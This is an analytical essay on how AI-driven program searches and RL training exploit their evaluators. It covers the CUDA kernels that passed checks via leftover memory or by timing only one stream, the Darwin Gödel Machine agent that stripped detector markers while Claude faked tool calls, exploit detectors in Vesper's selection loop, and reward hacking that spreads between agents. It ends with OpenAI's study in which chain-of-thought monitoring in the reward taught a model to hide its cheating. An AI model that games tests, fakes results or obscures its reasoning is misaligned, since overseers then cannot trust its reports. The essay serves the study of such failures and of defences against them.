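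The metric for probes also changed during the project. The search minimised the largest of several weighted error rates, but the final comparison used a weighted average with different weights, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Under the search metric, a candidate's score stays the same when it gets worse on one type of error, as long as another type's weighted error rate remains the largest. Kramár and colleagues correctly retrained the chosen architectures and scored every probe with the final metric.

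One remaining problem was that the search had received results on some long-prompt data that the researchers otherwise reserved for evaluation. They argue that this didn't contaminate the comparison much, because the final architecture also performed strongly on another model with different data. That is better evidence than the original test set can provide, but the other datasets contained no comparable shift from short to long prompts, so the claim about long prompts has the least independent support.

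### The AI CUDA Engineer

In the cases so far, the people running the search found the exploits themselves. But outside readers found the problem with Sakana AI's results after the Tokyo company published them in February 2025.

Sakana's system, the AI CUDA Engineer, used LLMs and evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The tasks came from KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark of 250 machine-learning operations and models written in the PyTorch library. KernelBench's evaluator runs the original PyTorch code and the new kernel on the same random inputs, checks that the outputs match within a tolerance, and measures how much faster the kernel is. Sakana announced on 20 February that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common PyTorch operations.

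Sakana had released the kernels, so anyone with a suitable chip could test them. Within about a day, users of the social network X reported that some didn't work. One kernel with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times was roughly three times slower than PyTorch. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, noted that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results, which should have been a warning.

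Readers traced the fault to how the evaluator handled memory. The evaluator first computed the correct answer with PyTorch, and the chip then released the memory that held it. When the kernel allocated memory for its own output, it could receive the same block, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that did almost no work, and so ran very fast, could pass the check by leaving that answer untouched.

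Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases, along with other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company said it had made its evaluator more robust and would revise the paper. The memory flaw is simple to fix once someone knows about it. The evaluator can fill the output block with meaningless values before running the kernel, or run the kernel before computing the correct answer.

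Repairing the evaluator changed the same code's score from 150 times faster than PyTorch to three times slower, a factor of 450. An average that included even a few such kernels would be a very poor measure of the others.

Robert Lange and colleagues at Sakana published the revised work in September 2025 as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. It introduces robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions, and adds LLM verifiers that filter out incorrect kernels. Varying the inputs fixes more than a patch for the memory flaw would, because it also catches kernels that work only for one case. But the verifiers are part of the search, so incorrect kernels that fool them have an advantage over those they catch.

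In July 2025, *CUDA-L1*, by Xiaoya Li and colleagues, described a new kind of exploit on KernelBench, found by a model trained with reinforcement learning on the benchmark's tasks. A graphics chip can process several queues of work, called streams, at the same time, but the evaluator timed only the main one. The model learned to move work to other streams, so the clock stopped before the work was finished. Of 250 generated programs, 82 used this trick, and the apparent average speed-up was 18-fold. Clearing old memory would not have prevented it, because the flaw was in the timing and the programs could still return correct answers. The researchers changed the evaluator to wait for every stream to finish before stopping the clock.

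They also built a database of known exploits and had another LLM inspect programs whose reward suddenly jumped. This LLM resembles AlphaEvolve's critique agent, but it examines candidate programs during training, while the critique agent examines the evaluator beforehand. Like the critique agent, it can miss exploits, since one that raises the reward gradually would not trigger an inspection.

### Keeping repairs under control

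A team should at least number each version of the evaluator and store that number with every score. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a higher score came from a better program or a changed evaluator. The version should cover everything that affects the result, including the test data, tolerances, random seeds and, for speed measurements, the hardware. The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* had trouble with much simpler bookkeeping. One said that "telling my experiments apart is really difficult", and another asked for a tree of modifications and a better way to restore earlier versions.

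Versioning also lets the team test a repair. The team can keep every exploit it has found, along with a few known valid solutions, and run them all after each change to check that the exploits fail and the valid solutions pass. This would catch an AI assistant that had deleted an earlier check, or a repair so strict that it rejected valid solutions. It can't reveal a flaw that no stored exploit uses.

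After each change to the evaluator, the team should also rescore old candidates, starting with those the search still uses. Otherwise an exploit that the repaired evaluator would reject keeps its old score in the archive and continues to serve as a parent. AlphaEvolve can generate tens of thousands of programs in a run. If each evaluation takes 100 seconds, rescoring 20,000 programs takes about 560 processor-hours, or less than six hours on 100 processors. Rescoring mathematical constructions can take much less computation, because the team can store the object that each program found and check only that.

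Rescoring candidates with the repaired evaluator makes them comparable, but a fair comparison of the search methods requires rerunning them all under that evaluator. If one method ran under the old evaluator and spent most of its budget refining an exploit, its programs that don't use the exploit will probably look weak beside those of a method that ran under the repaired one, because the first search was under little pressure to improve them.

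The last safeguard is a check whose results are never used to repair the evaluator. Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking metrics that the search doesn't optimise. They usually ran a small search, worked out why these held-out metrics lagged behind the optimised ones, and then ran a larger search. This is a good way to find flaws, but it turns the held-out metrics into feedback, because people use them to change the evaluator. After several rounds, the evaluator will favour candidates that do well on those metrics, even though the search never receives them. The team then needs separate data or tests for the final result. If it uses a failure on that check to make another repair, it needs a new check.

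Mathematics is partly exempt from this rule. Georgiev and colleagues searched for certain polynomials using values at a limited number of points, then checked the results on a finer set. For one construction, they also obtained a formal proof that a computer could verify. A proof doesn't become less reliable with repeated use, because it covers every case and leaves no sample to overfit. People only need to check whether the formal statement matches what they meant.

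Kernels and probes have no equivalent, because their quality depends on inputs that nobody can list in full. For the AI CUDA Engineer, outside users made the final check with their own hardware and test code. This check worked because Sakana had published the kernels and nobody had used those users' tests to build the evaluator.

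## A detector used as a score: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Sakana AI, the company behind the AI CUDA Engineer, also took part in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a search for better coding agents in which the agents write their own successors. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the DGM tests each rewritten agent on a benchmark instead.

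In a supplementary experiment, the researchers built a detector for false claims of tool use and made its result the score. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on.

### How the agents produce new agents

Each agent consists of a frozen LLM and the code around it, including its prompts, tools and workflow. The first agent had only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each iteration, the DGM picks a parent from its archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a failed task, then proposes one improvement. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a new agent. The DGM scores this agent and archives it if it can still edit code.

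Over 80 iterations, the best agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which consists of real software issues from GitHub, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is its score on a scale from 0 to 1 and n is the number of its children that can edit code. Agents with a perfect score can't become parents.

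Evaluation results also reach later agents through o1's prompt. In the SWE-bench experiment, this prompt included the private tests used to determine whether an agent has solved a task. An agent could have hard-coded the answers, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this when they inspected the logs and code changes. The best agent from the SWE-bench search also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, although the search had never used Polyglot.

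### Tool calls that never happened

The agents in the supplementary experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), an Anthropic model that is now several generations old. When its context was very long and full of earlier tool calls, Claude tended to write a tool call and its result as plain text instead of calling the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests of the Django web framework had passed in 0.001 seconds, although no test had run. It said such a short time was expected because the tests only simulated the database program.

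Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes how the fake log stays in the agent's context, so the agent later proceeds as if its changes had passed the tests.

To detect these fakes, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. They then searched Claude's plain text for those markers. Only the agent's code was supposed to write them, so a marker in Claude's text meant Claude had imitated a tool call.

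The Darwin Gödel Machine paper evaluated each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. For each task, an agent could earn up to one point for having no fake calls in the log. If it had none, it could earn up to one more for using tools every time it called Claude. The score was the average over the three tasks, so it ranged from 0 to 2. As described, fixing the software issue earned no points.

The researchers told the agents not to change the markers. They also hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, because they had found that exploits were more frequent when the functions were visible, though they don't report by how much. But the markers were still in each agent's own code, where the agent could see and edit them.

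### A score of 1.67 and a score of 2

Zhang and colleagues ran this search once, for 150 iterations, and describe two of the resulting agents. Node 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool calls, then tried several ways to handle fake ones. One was to delete a fake call from Claude's output when the agent's code found that no tool had run. The researchers consider node 96 a partial solution with no exploit.

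If each part of the score was worth either zero or one point, node 96's 1.67 means it earned five points out of six. In that case, the detector found no fake calls in any of the three tasks, and the node lost one point because it didn't use tools in every call on one task.

Node 114, only two modifications away from the first agent, scored a perfect 2. The decisive edit replaced the marked log entries with an unmarked record of the same tool name, input and result. Claude then had no markers to copy, so its fake calls no longer contained the markers the detector searched for. According to the researchers, the underlying problem remained.

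The edit looks like routine tidying. A comment in the code describes the new record as a structured format that replaces text markers. We can't tell from the code whether the LLM was trying to defeat the detector or just preferred a cleaner log. Either way, the edit exploited the evaluator and broke an explicit instruction.

Zhang and colleagues don't explain how node 114 earned the points for tool use when its log contained no markers. The function may have checked only the calls it recognised. With none to check, it would have found nothing wrong.

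Node 96's ancestors had also changed the text that the detector read. Deleting a fake call removes its markers, so the score can improve even if Claude fakes calls as often as before. But a deleted call can't mislead the agent later, whereas node 114 left the fake calls in place. We can't tell from the score alone whether a node deleted the fake calls, made node 114's change, or whether Claude has stopped faking calls.

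### Which conditions the failure needed

Let r(x) be the log that agent x produces, and D the detector that reads it. The search was then trying to

maximise D(r(x)).

An agent can raise this score by behaving differently or by changing how its code writes r. Hiding D doesn't prevent the agent from changing r.

The detector's result strongly influenced which agents became parents. Zhang and colleagues don't say how they fitted the 0-to-2 score into the formula for choosing parents, but halving it is the obvious way. An agent with a score of 1 would then be about 75 times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of 0 and the same number of children. On the same assumption, node 114 would have been ineligible because its score was perfect, so it could win the search but not pass its exploit on to descendants. A version with a slightly lower score could have had many descendants.

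Two conditions could have been different, with these likely results:

| | The detector's result is the score | The detector's result only goes to a log |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can edit the markers | Removing the markers wins, as node 114 did | An agent may remove the markers by accident, and nothing rewards it for doing so |
| Agents can't edit the markers | This exploit is impossible, but others remain | The detector keeps working and gives independent information |

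The exploit required write access to the markers. The edit itself could have happened even if the detector had not been used as a score, since an LLM could rewrite the logging code for many reasons. But using the detector as a score made an agent with a broken detector the best result of the search.

Suppose the researchers had selected agents by their coding ability, only logged the detector's output, and kept that output out of o1's prompt so that o1 could not use it to propose changes that lowered the reading. An agent might still have removed the markers while tidying its code. If it was also good at coding, its descendants would have inherited the unmarked log, and the chart would have shown fake calls disappearing from the population. A monitor can therefore fail even when its output has no influence on the search, because the system it monitors can edit its inputs.

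Suppose the detector was the score but the agent could not alter the markers. The researchers could have placed a small program between the agent and Claude to record every response before the agent's code handled it. Node 114's edit would not have affected this record. However, some exploits would still work because they need no access to the detector's inputs. Claude could write "I ran the tests and they passed", which contains no marker, and an agent could earn the points for using tools by running a harmless command in every call.

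Locking the agent's existing log would have prevented some useful changes, because node 96's ancestors made progress partly by improving it. Keeping a separate record for the detector avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that future systems could include an unmodifiable part able to evaluate the rest and halt it. In the DGM, agents already could not change the code that maintains the archive and chooses parents. The researchers would like later versions to let agents improve this code too, which would allow agents to change the rule that uses the detector's output as well as the detector's inputs.

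A simpler repair would be to give a log with no markers a score of zero. It is hard to fix a software issue without using any tools, so a log without markers is a sign of missing data. Kramár and colleagues made a similar repair to their jailbreak evaluator.

The researchers could also have retested the detector after every modification by running the new agent with a scripted LLM that fakes a tool call, then rejecting the agent if the detector missed the fake. A later system, described in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), uses a comparable test for changes to the evaluator itself. It lets evaluators evolve along with the agents but keeps the objective fixed within each phase of the search. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that a new evaluator can replace the old one only if it does better on trusted examples with known answers. The system then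 removes the old evaluator's scores. This protects against a worse evaluator as long as the trusted examples remain representative, but it wouldn't by itself stop an agent from changing what a good evaluator reads.

### Finding the exploit in the lineage

The DGM archive records every agent's ancestors and code changes. Sakana AI says this record made the marker removal easy to detect, but that preventing such attempts needs more work. Zhang and colleagues note that a complete lineage also lets people undo changes and analyse them later. They ran all agents in isolated sandboxes with time limits to protect the host system.

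Sandboxing limits the damage an agent can do, but it did not affect this exploit, because node 114's parent changed only code it had permission to change. The researchers read the lineage after the failure. Without that inspection, or a look at Claude's actual output, they could have reported node 114 as a complete solution.

Node 114 was unusually easy to inspect. Its lineage contained two modifications, its perfect score was a reason to look closely, and the readers knew what the markers were for. Someone who didn't know could easily have approved the edit as a better log format. Longer lineages also take much more work to read. In the main experiment, the changes leading to the best SWE-bench agent fill about 14 pages of the paper's appendix. An automated reader could help, as long as its flags don't influence the search.

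A quicker check would be to compare the score with the model's raw output on a few tasks, since the fake calls would still appear there even without markers. The code repository for *Darwin Gödel Machine* links to the model logs from the paper's experiments, so outsiders can do some of this checking.

The experiment is good evidence that this exploit is possible, but weak evidence of how often to expect it. Because the exploit occurred in the only run, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is 2.5% to 100% of runs. Sakana AI writes that the markers were removed "in some cases", which suggests more than one, but gives no count. The experiment also had no control in which the agents couldn't edit the markers.

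Three tasks are a small sample for judging whether an agent has stopped faking calls. Zhang and colleagues argue that three are enough because an agent that fakes calls on one task will probably do so on others. That is reasonable if faking is a stable trait of the agent. But if an agent fakes calls on 30% of tasks, independently of one another, it has a 34% chance of a clean record on all three. In a search through 150 agents, some would appear to have stopped faking by luck alone. This uncertainty affects node 96's score more than the finding about node 114, which is based on the code change.

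A larger experiment could compare ten runs in which agents can edit the markers with ten in which they can't, and have people inspect the best agents from both groups. This would show whether agents that can't remove the markers find other exploits instead. The paper estimates that evaluating one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $350, so three tasks would cost about $17.50. Evaluating 150 agents in each of the 20 runs would cost about $52,500, not including the cost of writing the new agents.

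## An exploit detector inside the selection loop: Vesper

In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the detector's output was the score. In Vesper, published in May 2026 by Ishibashi and colleagues at the Japanese company NEC, the exploit detector only decides which programs can become parents. It never changes a score, but deciding which programs can become parents is enough to make it part of the effective objective.

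### From a finished program to a possible parent

Vesper works on the circle-packing problem described earlier, where the score is the sum of the radii of 26 circles in a unit square. For each new candidate, Vesper picks a parent, copies its files and starts a coding agent in the copy. The agent can read the code, run the evaluator and correct its mistakes over many steps before it submits a program. OpenEvolve's LLM, by contrast, has to write its changes in a single reply.

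The starting files include the evaluation code, and agents have unrestricted access to the files in their workspace. Ishibashi and colleagues don't say whether the official score comes from this copy of the evaluator or from a protected one.

Once a program has a score, a second agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper keeps programs flagged as exploits out of the pool of parents. It adds the others to the archive, along with a description of what the coding agent tried and its ideas for improvement. In half the experimental conditions, the coding agents could also search this archive while they worked, for example to find which changes had raised scores on other islands.

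The detector always runs on OpenAI's gpt-5.1-codex-mini. The coding agents use either that model or the stronger gpt-5.2-codex, so the detector sometimes runs on a weaker model than the agent it checks.

### What the filter selects for

Let g(S) be the average number of times that Vesper draws a program with score S as a parent once the program is in the pool. Let q(x) be the probability that the detector flags program x. Before its review, the program can expect

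(1 − q(x)) × g(S(x))

draws. The logarithm of this number is

log g(S(x)) + log(1 − q(x)).

The second term is a penalty for being flagged as suspicious by the detector. Nobody wrote it into the score, but selection acts on the sum of the two terms.

Suppose two exploits have the same score, but the detector flags one 90% of the time and the other 50% of the time. The second is five times as likely to enter the pool. If their descendants inherit these rates, the second exploit's line is 125 times as likely to survive three reviews. The detector also affects selection among programs that aren't exploits. An unusual but correct algorithm that it often mistakes for an exploit will have fewer descendants than a conventional one.

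A run of a few hundred candidates leaves little time for this kind of selection, and Ishibashi and colleagues did not test for it. But exploits can become more convincing even when nobody selects for it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) passed programs along chains of coding agents, each of which used its predecessor's work as a reference. One exploit ended the test program early with a success signal, and agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro justified it in the code more often and more persuasively as it passed along the chain. The researchers also tested separate LLM verifiers, which blocked most exploits but rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers accepted more exploits when they were shown that the program had passed the flawed evaluator, so Vesper's detector should not receive the score.

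*Steering RL Training*, a post from December 2025, compared penalising exploits with filtering them out of the training data. It used reinforcement learning on a small model that could pass programming problems by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Without intervention, the model ended up exploiting this flaw 79% of the time. With a perfect monitor, penalising flagged attempts reduced the rate to about 0%, and dropping them from training reduced it to 0.9%.

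The filter did slightly worse than the penalty because some attempts overwrote the test function but also solved the problem. These didn't count as exploits, so they stayed in the training data and reinforced overwriting tests. The difference was larger with imperfect monitors, where exploits rose above 20% of attempts in four runs with a filter and one with a penalty.

A penalty also has a drawback. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that monitors that give the model more information during training suppress exploits better, but models evade them more often. Vesper's filter differs from both interventions because the LLM is frozen. The filter can stop an exploit from having descendants, but it can't make the LLM less likely to write the same exploit again from a parent that contains no exploit.

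Some systems explicitly include the exploit detector's verdict in the reward. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) trains a model to do machine-learning engineering, using an LLM judge that checks each program before it runs and gives detected exploits a reward of −0.5. Only programs with a positive reward can become parents for improvement or crossover. The penalty therefore excludes the same programs as a filter would, but it makes the judge's influence visible in the reward.

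### Scores with and without the detector

Ishibashi and colleagues ran each condition twice, with a budget of 40 million tokens per run. Candidate numbers and flag rates are averages over the two runs, while the scores are the best from either run:

| Model writing the programs | Detector | Archive access | Candidates per run | Flagged | Highest recorded score | Best score up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
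| gpt-5.2-codex | On | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63110 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | On | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Off | Yes | 742 | – | over 10¹⁰ | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Off | No | 452 | – | over 10¹⁰ | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | On | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.61232 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | On | No | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Off | Yes | 90 | – | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |
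| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Off | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

Scores above 10¹⁰ are impossible. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all 26 circles are the same size, so the sum can't exceed √(26/π) ≈ 2.88. Without the detector, the stronger model's top program was therefore an exploit whether or not agents could access the archive.

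In the table, the stronger model did no better with the detector than without it, although Ishibashi and colleagues write that it did. Without archive access, the best valid scores are identical, and with archive access the score is lower with the detector. The task may be unable to show a benefit, because three conditions reached exactly 2.63599 and another came within 0.00001 of it. They have probably all found the same packing, and it may be impossible to improve on. Comparing how many tokens each condition needed to reach this score would be more informative.

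The detector also used part of the budget. With the stronger model, the search produced about a quarter fewer candidates when the detector was on. The paper attributes the weaker model's lower scores to this overhead, but the detector reduced that model's candidate count by only 3% to 8%. With two runs per condition, chance explains the lower scores at least as well.

For the conditions without a detector, "valid" means only that the score is at most 3, so a program whose circles overlapped slightly could pass. Making every circle 0.1% too large would add about 0.0026 to the score, more than the difference between AlphaEvolve's 2.6358 and the best human result of 2.6340. The repeated score of 2.63599 suggests that the reported packings are genuine, but passing the cut-off doesn't prove it.

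*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) uses a similar cut-off on the data-transfer task. Genuine programs reached about 0.010 and exploits typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015 after the search. This cut-off would miss an exploit that scored 0.012. Filtering after the search also can't undo the influence of exploits that the search already used as parents.

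### How much the flag rates show

Ishibashi and colleagues did not validate the detector that produced the flag rates, so the rates could be too high or too low. The paper also reports one of the rates inconsistently. The text gives 29 flagged programs out of 352 (8.2%), but the table gives an average of 26 out of 338 (7.8%). The text may describe only one of the two runs.

Circle packing makes it unusually easy to validate a detector. A short program outside the agent's workspace could check every finished packing by comparing the 325 pairs of circles and testing each circle against the four sides of the square. This would show which flagged programs had produced valid packings and which unflagged ones had not. Ishibashi and colleagues count hard-coding the expected output as an exploit, so the detector may have flagged programs that only contained the coordinates of a good packing. The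 check would accept these programs, as it should, because the coordinates are a legitimate answer when the task is a mathematical construction.

The same check would make the detector largely unnecessary. When Oved and colleagues examined the best programs from 120 circle-packing runs, they found no exploits, because their evaluator validates the packing itself. Their model, GPT-5 mini, differed from Vesper's but did find exploits on the scheduling task, so the exploits in Vesper probably depended on a weakness in its evaluator or on the agents' access to the evaluation code.

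When the detector was on, no recorded score exceeded 2.63599, so it can't have missed an exploit with an impossible score. But rejecting every score above 2.88 would also have caught those exploits, without using any tokens. A detector that reads code is most useful for exploits with plausible scores, and this detector's accuracy on those is unknown.

Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The detector flagged none of the weaker model's programs, of which there were about 376. The same model wrote and reviewed them, so it could have missed its own exploits, but the highest scores in the runs without a detector were also plausible, which supports the low count. The difference between the two models therefore looks real for this evaluator, but comparing two models on one task gives only weak evidence of a general trend.

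### One missed exploit and 70% of the parents

Even if a detector catches nearly every exploit, a search can still draw most of its parents from the few it misses. Vesper, for example, has five islands, each with room for five programs. It draws 70% of parents from the top 20% of an island by score and 30% from the rest. On a full island, the top 20% is one program, so an undetected exploit with the highest score receives 70% of the draws, and the other four programs receive 7.5% each.

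Suppose that 8% of candidates are exploits with very high scores and that the detector misses 5% of them. An exploit then gets through once in 250 candidates. In a run of 338 candidates, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.08 × 0.05)³³⁸ ≈ 74%.

With an exploit rate of 17% and 568 candidates, close to the figures with archive access, the chance is 99%.

The exploit then spreads to other islands. The islands are arranged in a ring, and after every 50 candidates Vesper copies the top 10% of each island to the adjacent ones. Each island holds five programs, so 10% is half a program. Assuming that Vesper rounds this up to one, copies in both directions and uses all islands equally, the exploit accounts for 14% of all parent draws when it first appears. Its share rises to 42% after one migration, when it is on three islands, and to 70% after the second, when it is on all five.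 This spread takes at most 100 candidates and starts with a single miss by a detector that catches 95% of exploits.

What happens next depends on whether the detector's mistakes are independent. If it reviews each descendant afresh and the descendants keep the exploit, it will flag 95% of them. The search will then waste about two-thirds of its candidates on programs that can't become parents, and the flag rate will jump. But descendants contain much of the code that fooled the detector the first time, so it will probably miss many of them too. They can then fill every place on the islands and receive all the draws. In that case the flag rate falls as the search gets worse, and anyone monitoring only the flags will think the exploits have stopped.

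Something similar happened in the scheduling runs that Oved and colleagues examined, which had no detector. In three of those runs, every entry in the upper part of the archive used the exploit.

In Vesper's runs without a detector, the stronger model still found the 2.63599 packing in conditions where some programs scored over 10¹⁰. This is more encouraging than Ishibashi and colleagues' warning that a single exploit with an inflated score can make the rest of a search "effectively meaningless". The exploits may have appeared late, or agents that started from an exploit may have replaced it with a genuine algorithm. The paper doesn't report when the exploits and the best packing appeared, so we can't tell.

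Changing the selection rule would limit the damage. Vesper could cap the share of draws that any one program and its close relatives receive. It could also have a stronger model review a program again before it becomes the best on an island. Few programs reach that position, so the second review would take little compute and would cover the programs with the most influence.

### What agents can learn from the archive

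With the stronger model, the detector flagged twice as large a share of candidates when agents could search the archive. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that archive access had no clear benefit, and they don't discuss the higher flag rate. They suggest that reading the archive uses tokens and so reduces the number of candidates. This explanation fits the weaker model's results, but with access the stronger model produced about 65% more candidates and used about 40% fewer tokens on each.

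One explanation for both changes is that agents copied what they found, sometimes including exploits, instead of working out a solution. The paper offers no direct evidence for this. Each condition had only two runs, and candidates within a run aren't independent, so a single run in which an exploit spread could account for much of the difference.

It is also unclear which exploits the agents could read. Ishibashi and colleagues say that only programs that pass the review enter the archive, but also that agents can use the archive to learn which approaches failed. If agents can still read flagged programs, the filter keeps those programs from becoming parents but not from appearing as examples in an agent's prompt. Even if Vesper removes them, agents could learn from an exploit that the detector missed.

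Hu and colleagues show that exploits can spread in this way. They trained small open-weight models that exploited a flawed test system, then gave those models' programs to other models as references. When given five references that used one such exploit, Claude Opus 4.7 produced exploits in 74% of its programs and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. GPT-5.5 produced exploits more often after its first program failed and it received the error messages, reaching about a quarter of cases in some settings. Vesper's agents are in a similar position because they run the evaluator as they work.

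The researchers also derive a condition for an exploit to spread along a chain of agents. While exploits are still rare, each round multiplies their share of the passing programs by

R = kθ / u,

where k is the number of references an agent sees, θ is the probability that it adopts the exploit when exactly one of them contains it, and u is its success rate when none do. With k = 5, θ = 10% and u = 40%, R is 1.25 and the exploit spreads. If the task is easier and u is 80%, R is about 0.63 and the exploit dies out, because genuine solutions outnumber it.

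A detector that misses 5% of exploits and wrongly rejects 10% of genuine solutions reduces R from 1.25 to 1.25 × 0.05/0.9 ≈ 0.07. This formula assumes that agents are equally likely to see any passing program, but Vesper draws parents by score, so a single missed exploit can have far more influence than its share of the population suggests. The same is probably true of archive access, since an agent looking for ideas will tend to look at the highest-scoring programs.

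### The accepted-shortcut experiment

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports that 94% of coding agents broke a rule after they saw a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. The preprint covers 17 preregistered experiments by a single researcher at Harvard Business School and has not yet been peer reviewed.

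Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade special code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, with those that passed the tests labelled "accepted".

The 94% and 4% figures appear to come from teams whose records filled up with their members' own work, so agents were not randomly assigned to see a cheat. The model may cheat more often on some problems than on others, which would produce both more cheats in the record and more cheating by the agents who read it. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. If every agent had the same 33% chance of cheating, a team of 16 would have no cheats only about 0.2% of the time. The agents who saw only honest work therefore probably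 came mostly from small teams or from problems on which the model seldom cheats.

A later experiment avoids this problem because Vaid planted the records. When a record contained one accepted cheat instead of none, gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%, and gpt-5.6-luna's from 44% to 96%. These increases of 41 to 77 percentage points are better estimates of the effect than the 90-point difference between the teams. The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

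The experiment most relevant to Vesper replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Each cheat then appeared in the record shown to another agent, nearly always labelled "rejected", and 59 of those 172 agents (34%) cheated anyway. In other experiments with the same model, about 6% of agents cheated when they worked alone or had an empty record with no statement that passing programs would be accepted. These rates come from different experiments, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Still, a reviewer that catches almost every cheat evidently doesn't stop agents from copying the cheats they can see.

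A program can do well at circle packing without cheating, whereas Vaid's agents could pass these problems only by cheating. The rates therefore don't apply to Vesper, though the mechanism might.

Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help. Running Vesper with three versions of its archive could test this: one that shows agents every program, one that hides flagged programs and their descriptions, and one that agents can't search. A run with the stronger model costs about $391, so ten runs of each version would cost less than $12,000. Without relying on the detector, an exact geometric check kept out of the search could then count the exploits that produce invalid packings.

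## A chain-of-thought monitor added to the training reward

Vesper's detector acts only on programs, but adding a monitor to the training reward changes the model that writes them. If it is a reasoning model, which writes a chain of thought before it answers or acts, the chain of thought that the monitor reads may change too. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well a monitor could find exploits by reading the chain of thought, then trained a model to avoid the monitor's flags.

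### Detection with and without the chain of thought

The researchers first monitored a frontier model, from the same family as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, during its reinforcement learning. The model worked as a coding agent that had to add a feature to a software repository, and it earned a reward if all the unit tests passed. GPT-4o, a weaker model given a simple prompt, read each attempt and looked for signs of cheating on the tests.

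The agent discovered two exploits that worked in nearly every environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the test framework skip tests. Both leave recognisable strings in the code, so the researchers could count them afterwards with a text search. This gave them the monitor's recall, the share of these exploits that it had flagged:

| Monitor | What it read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both |
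|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 17% | 6% | 12% |

Giving GPT-4o access to the chain of thought reduced the share of exploits it missed from 40% to 5%. The agent often stated its plan openly, in one case with the words "Let's hack". The share of flagged attempts that contained one of the two exploits fell only slightly, from 81% to 77%, and some of the remaining flags were for other kinds of cheating, such as copying a reference solution left in the environment by mistake.

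These recall figures may not hold for rarer exploits, because nobody has a full list of those to check the monitor's flags against. Baker and colleagues also found chain-of-thought monitors less effective against simple tricks that fool a reward model with formatting or trigger phrases, perhaps because such tricks need no written reasoning.

In this run, the researchers used the monitor's flags to decide which environments to investigate and repair, but did not include its verdict in the reward. They describe this use of the flags as a very small evolutionary pressure towards exploits that the monitor misses, though they had no evidence that it affected the model.

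### Training with the verdict in the reward

For the second experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced reasoning model in coding environments that deliberately let it edit the unit tests, although its instructions told it not to. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed at least one after the researchers restored the originals. The reward did not include this check. GPT-4o was again the monitor, but it read only the chain of thought, so that the researchers could isolate the effect of training pressure on that text.

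The baseline agent only had to pass the tests, while a second agent had to pass them without triggering the monitor. The baseline agent cheated more as training went on, and the monitor caught almost all of it from about halfway through training. The second agent cheated less and produced more correct solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to near zero. Its chains of thought read like ordinary work on the problem and did not mention the cheat.

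Baker and colleagues present these rates as curves without listing values, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size. They also tested what would happen if a user kept sampling solutions until the monitor accepted one, up to a limit of 32:

| Point in training | Monitor kept out of the reward | Monitor in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Few accepted solutions cheat | As few accepted solutions cheat, and more are genuine |
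| About a quarter of the way | Still few accepted solutions cheat | The share that cheat starts to rise quickly |
| About halfway | Often the monitor rejects all 32 | The monitor always accepts one |

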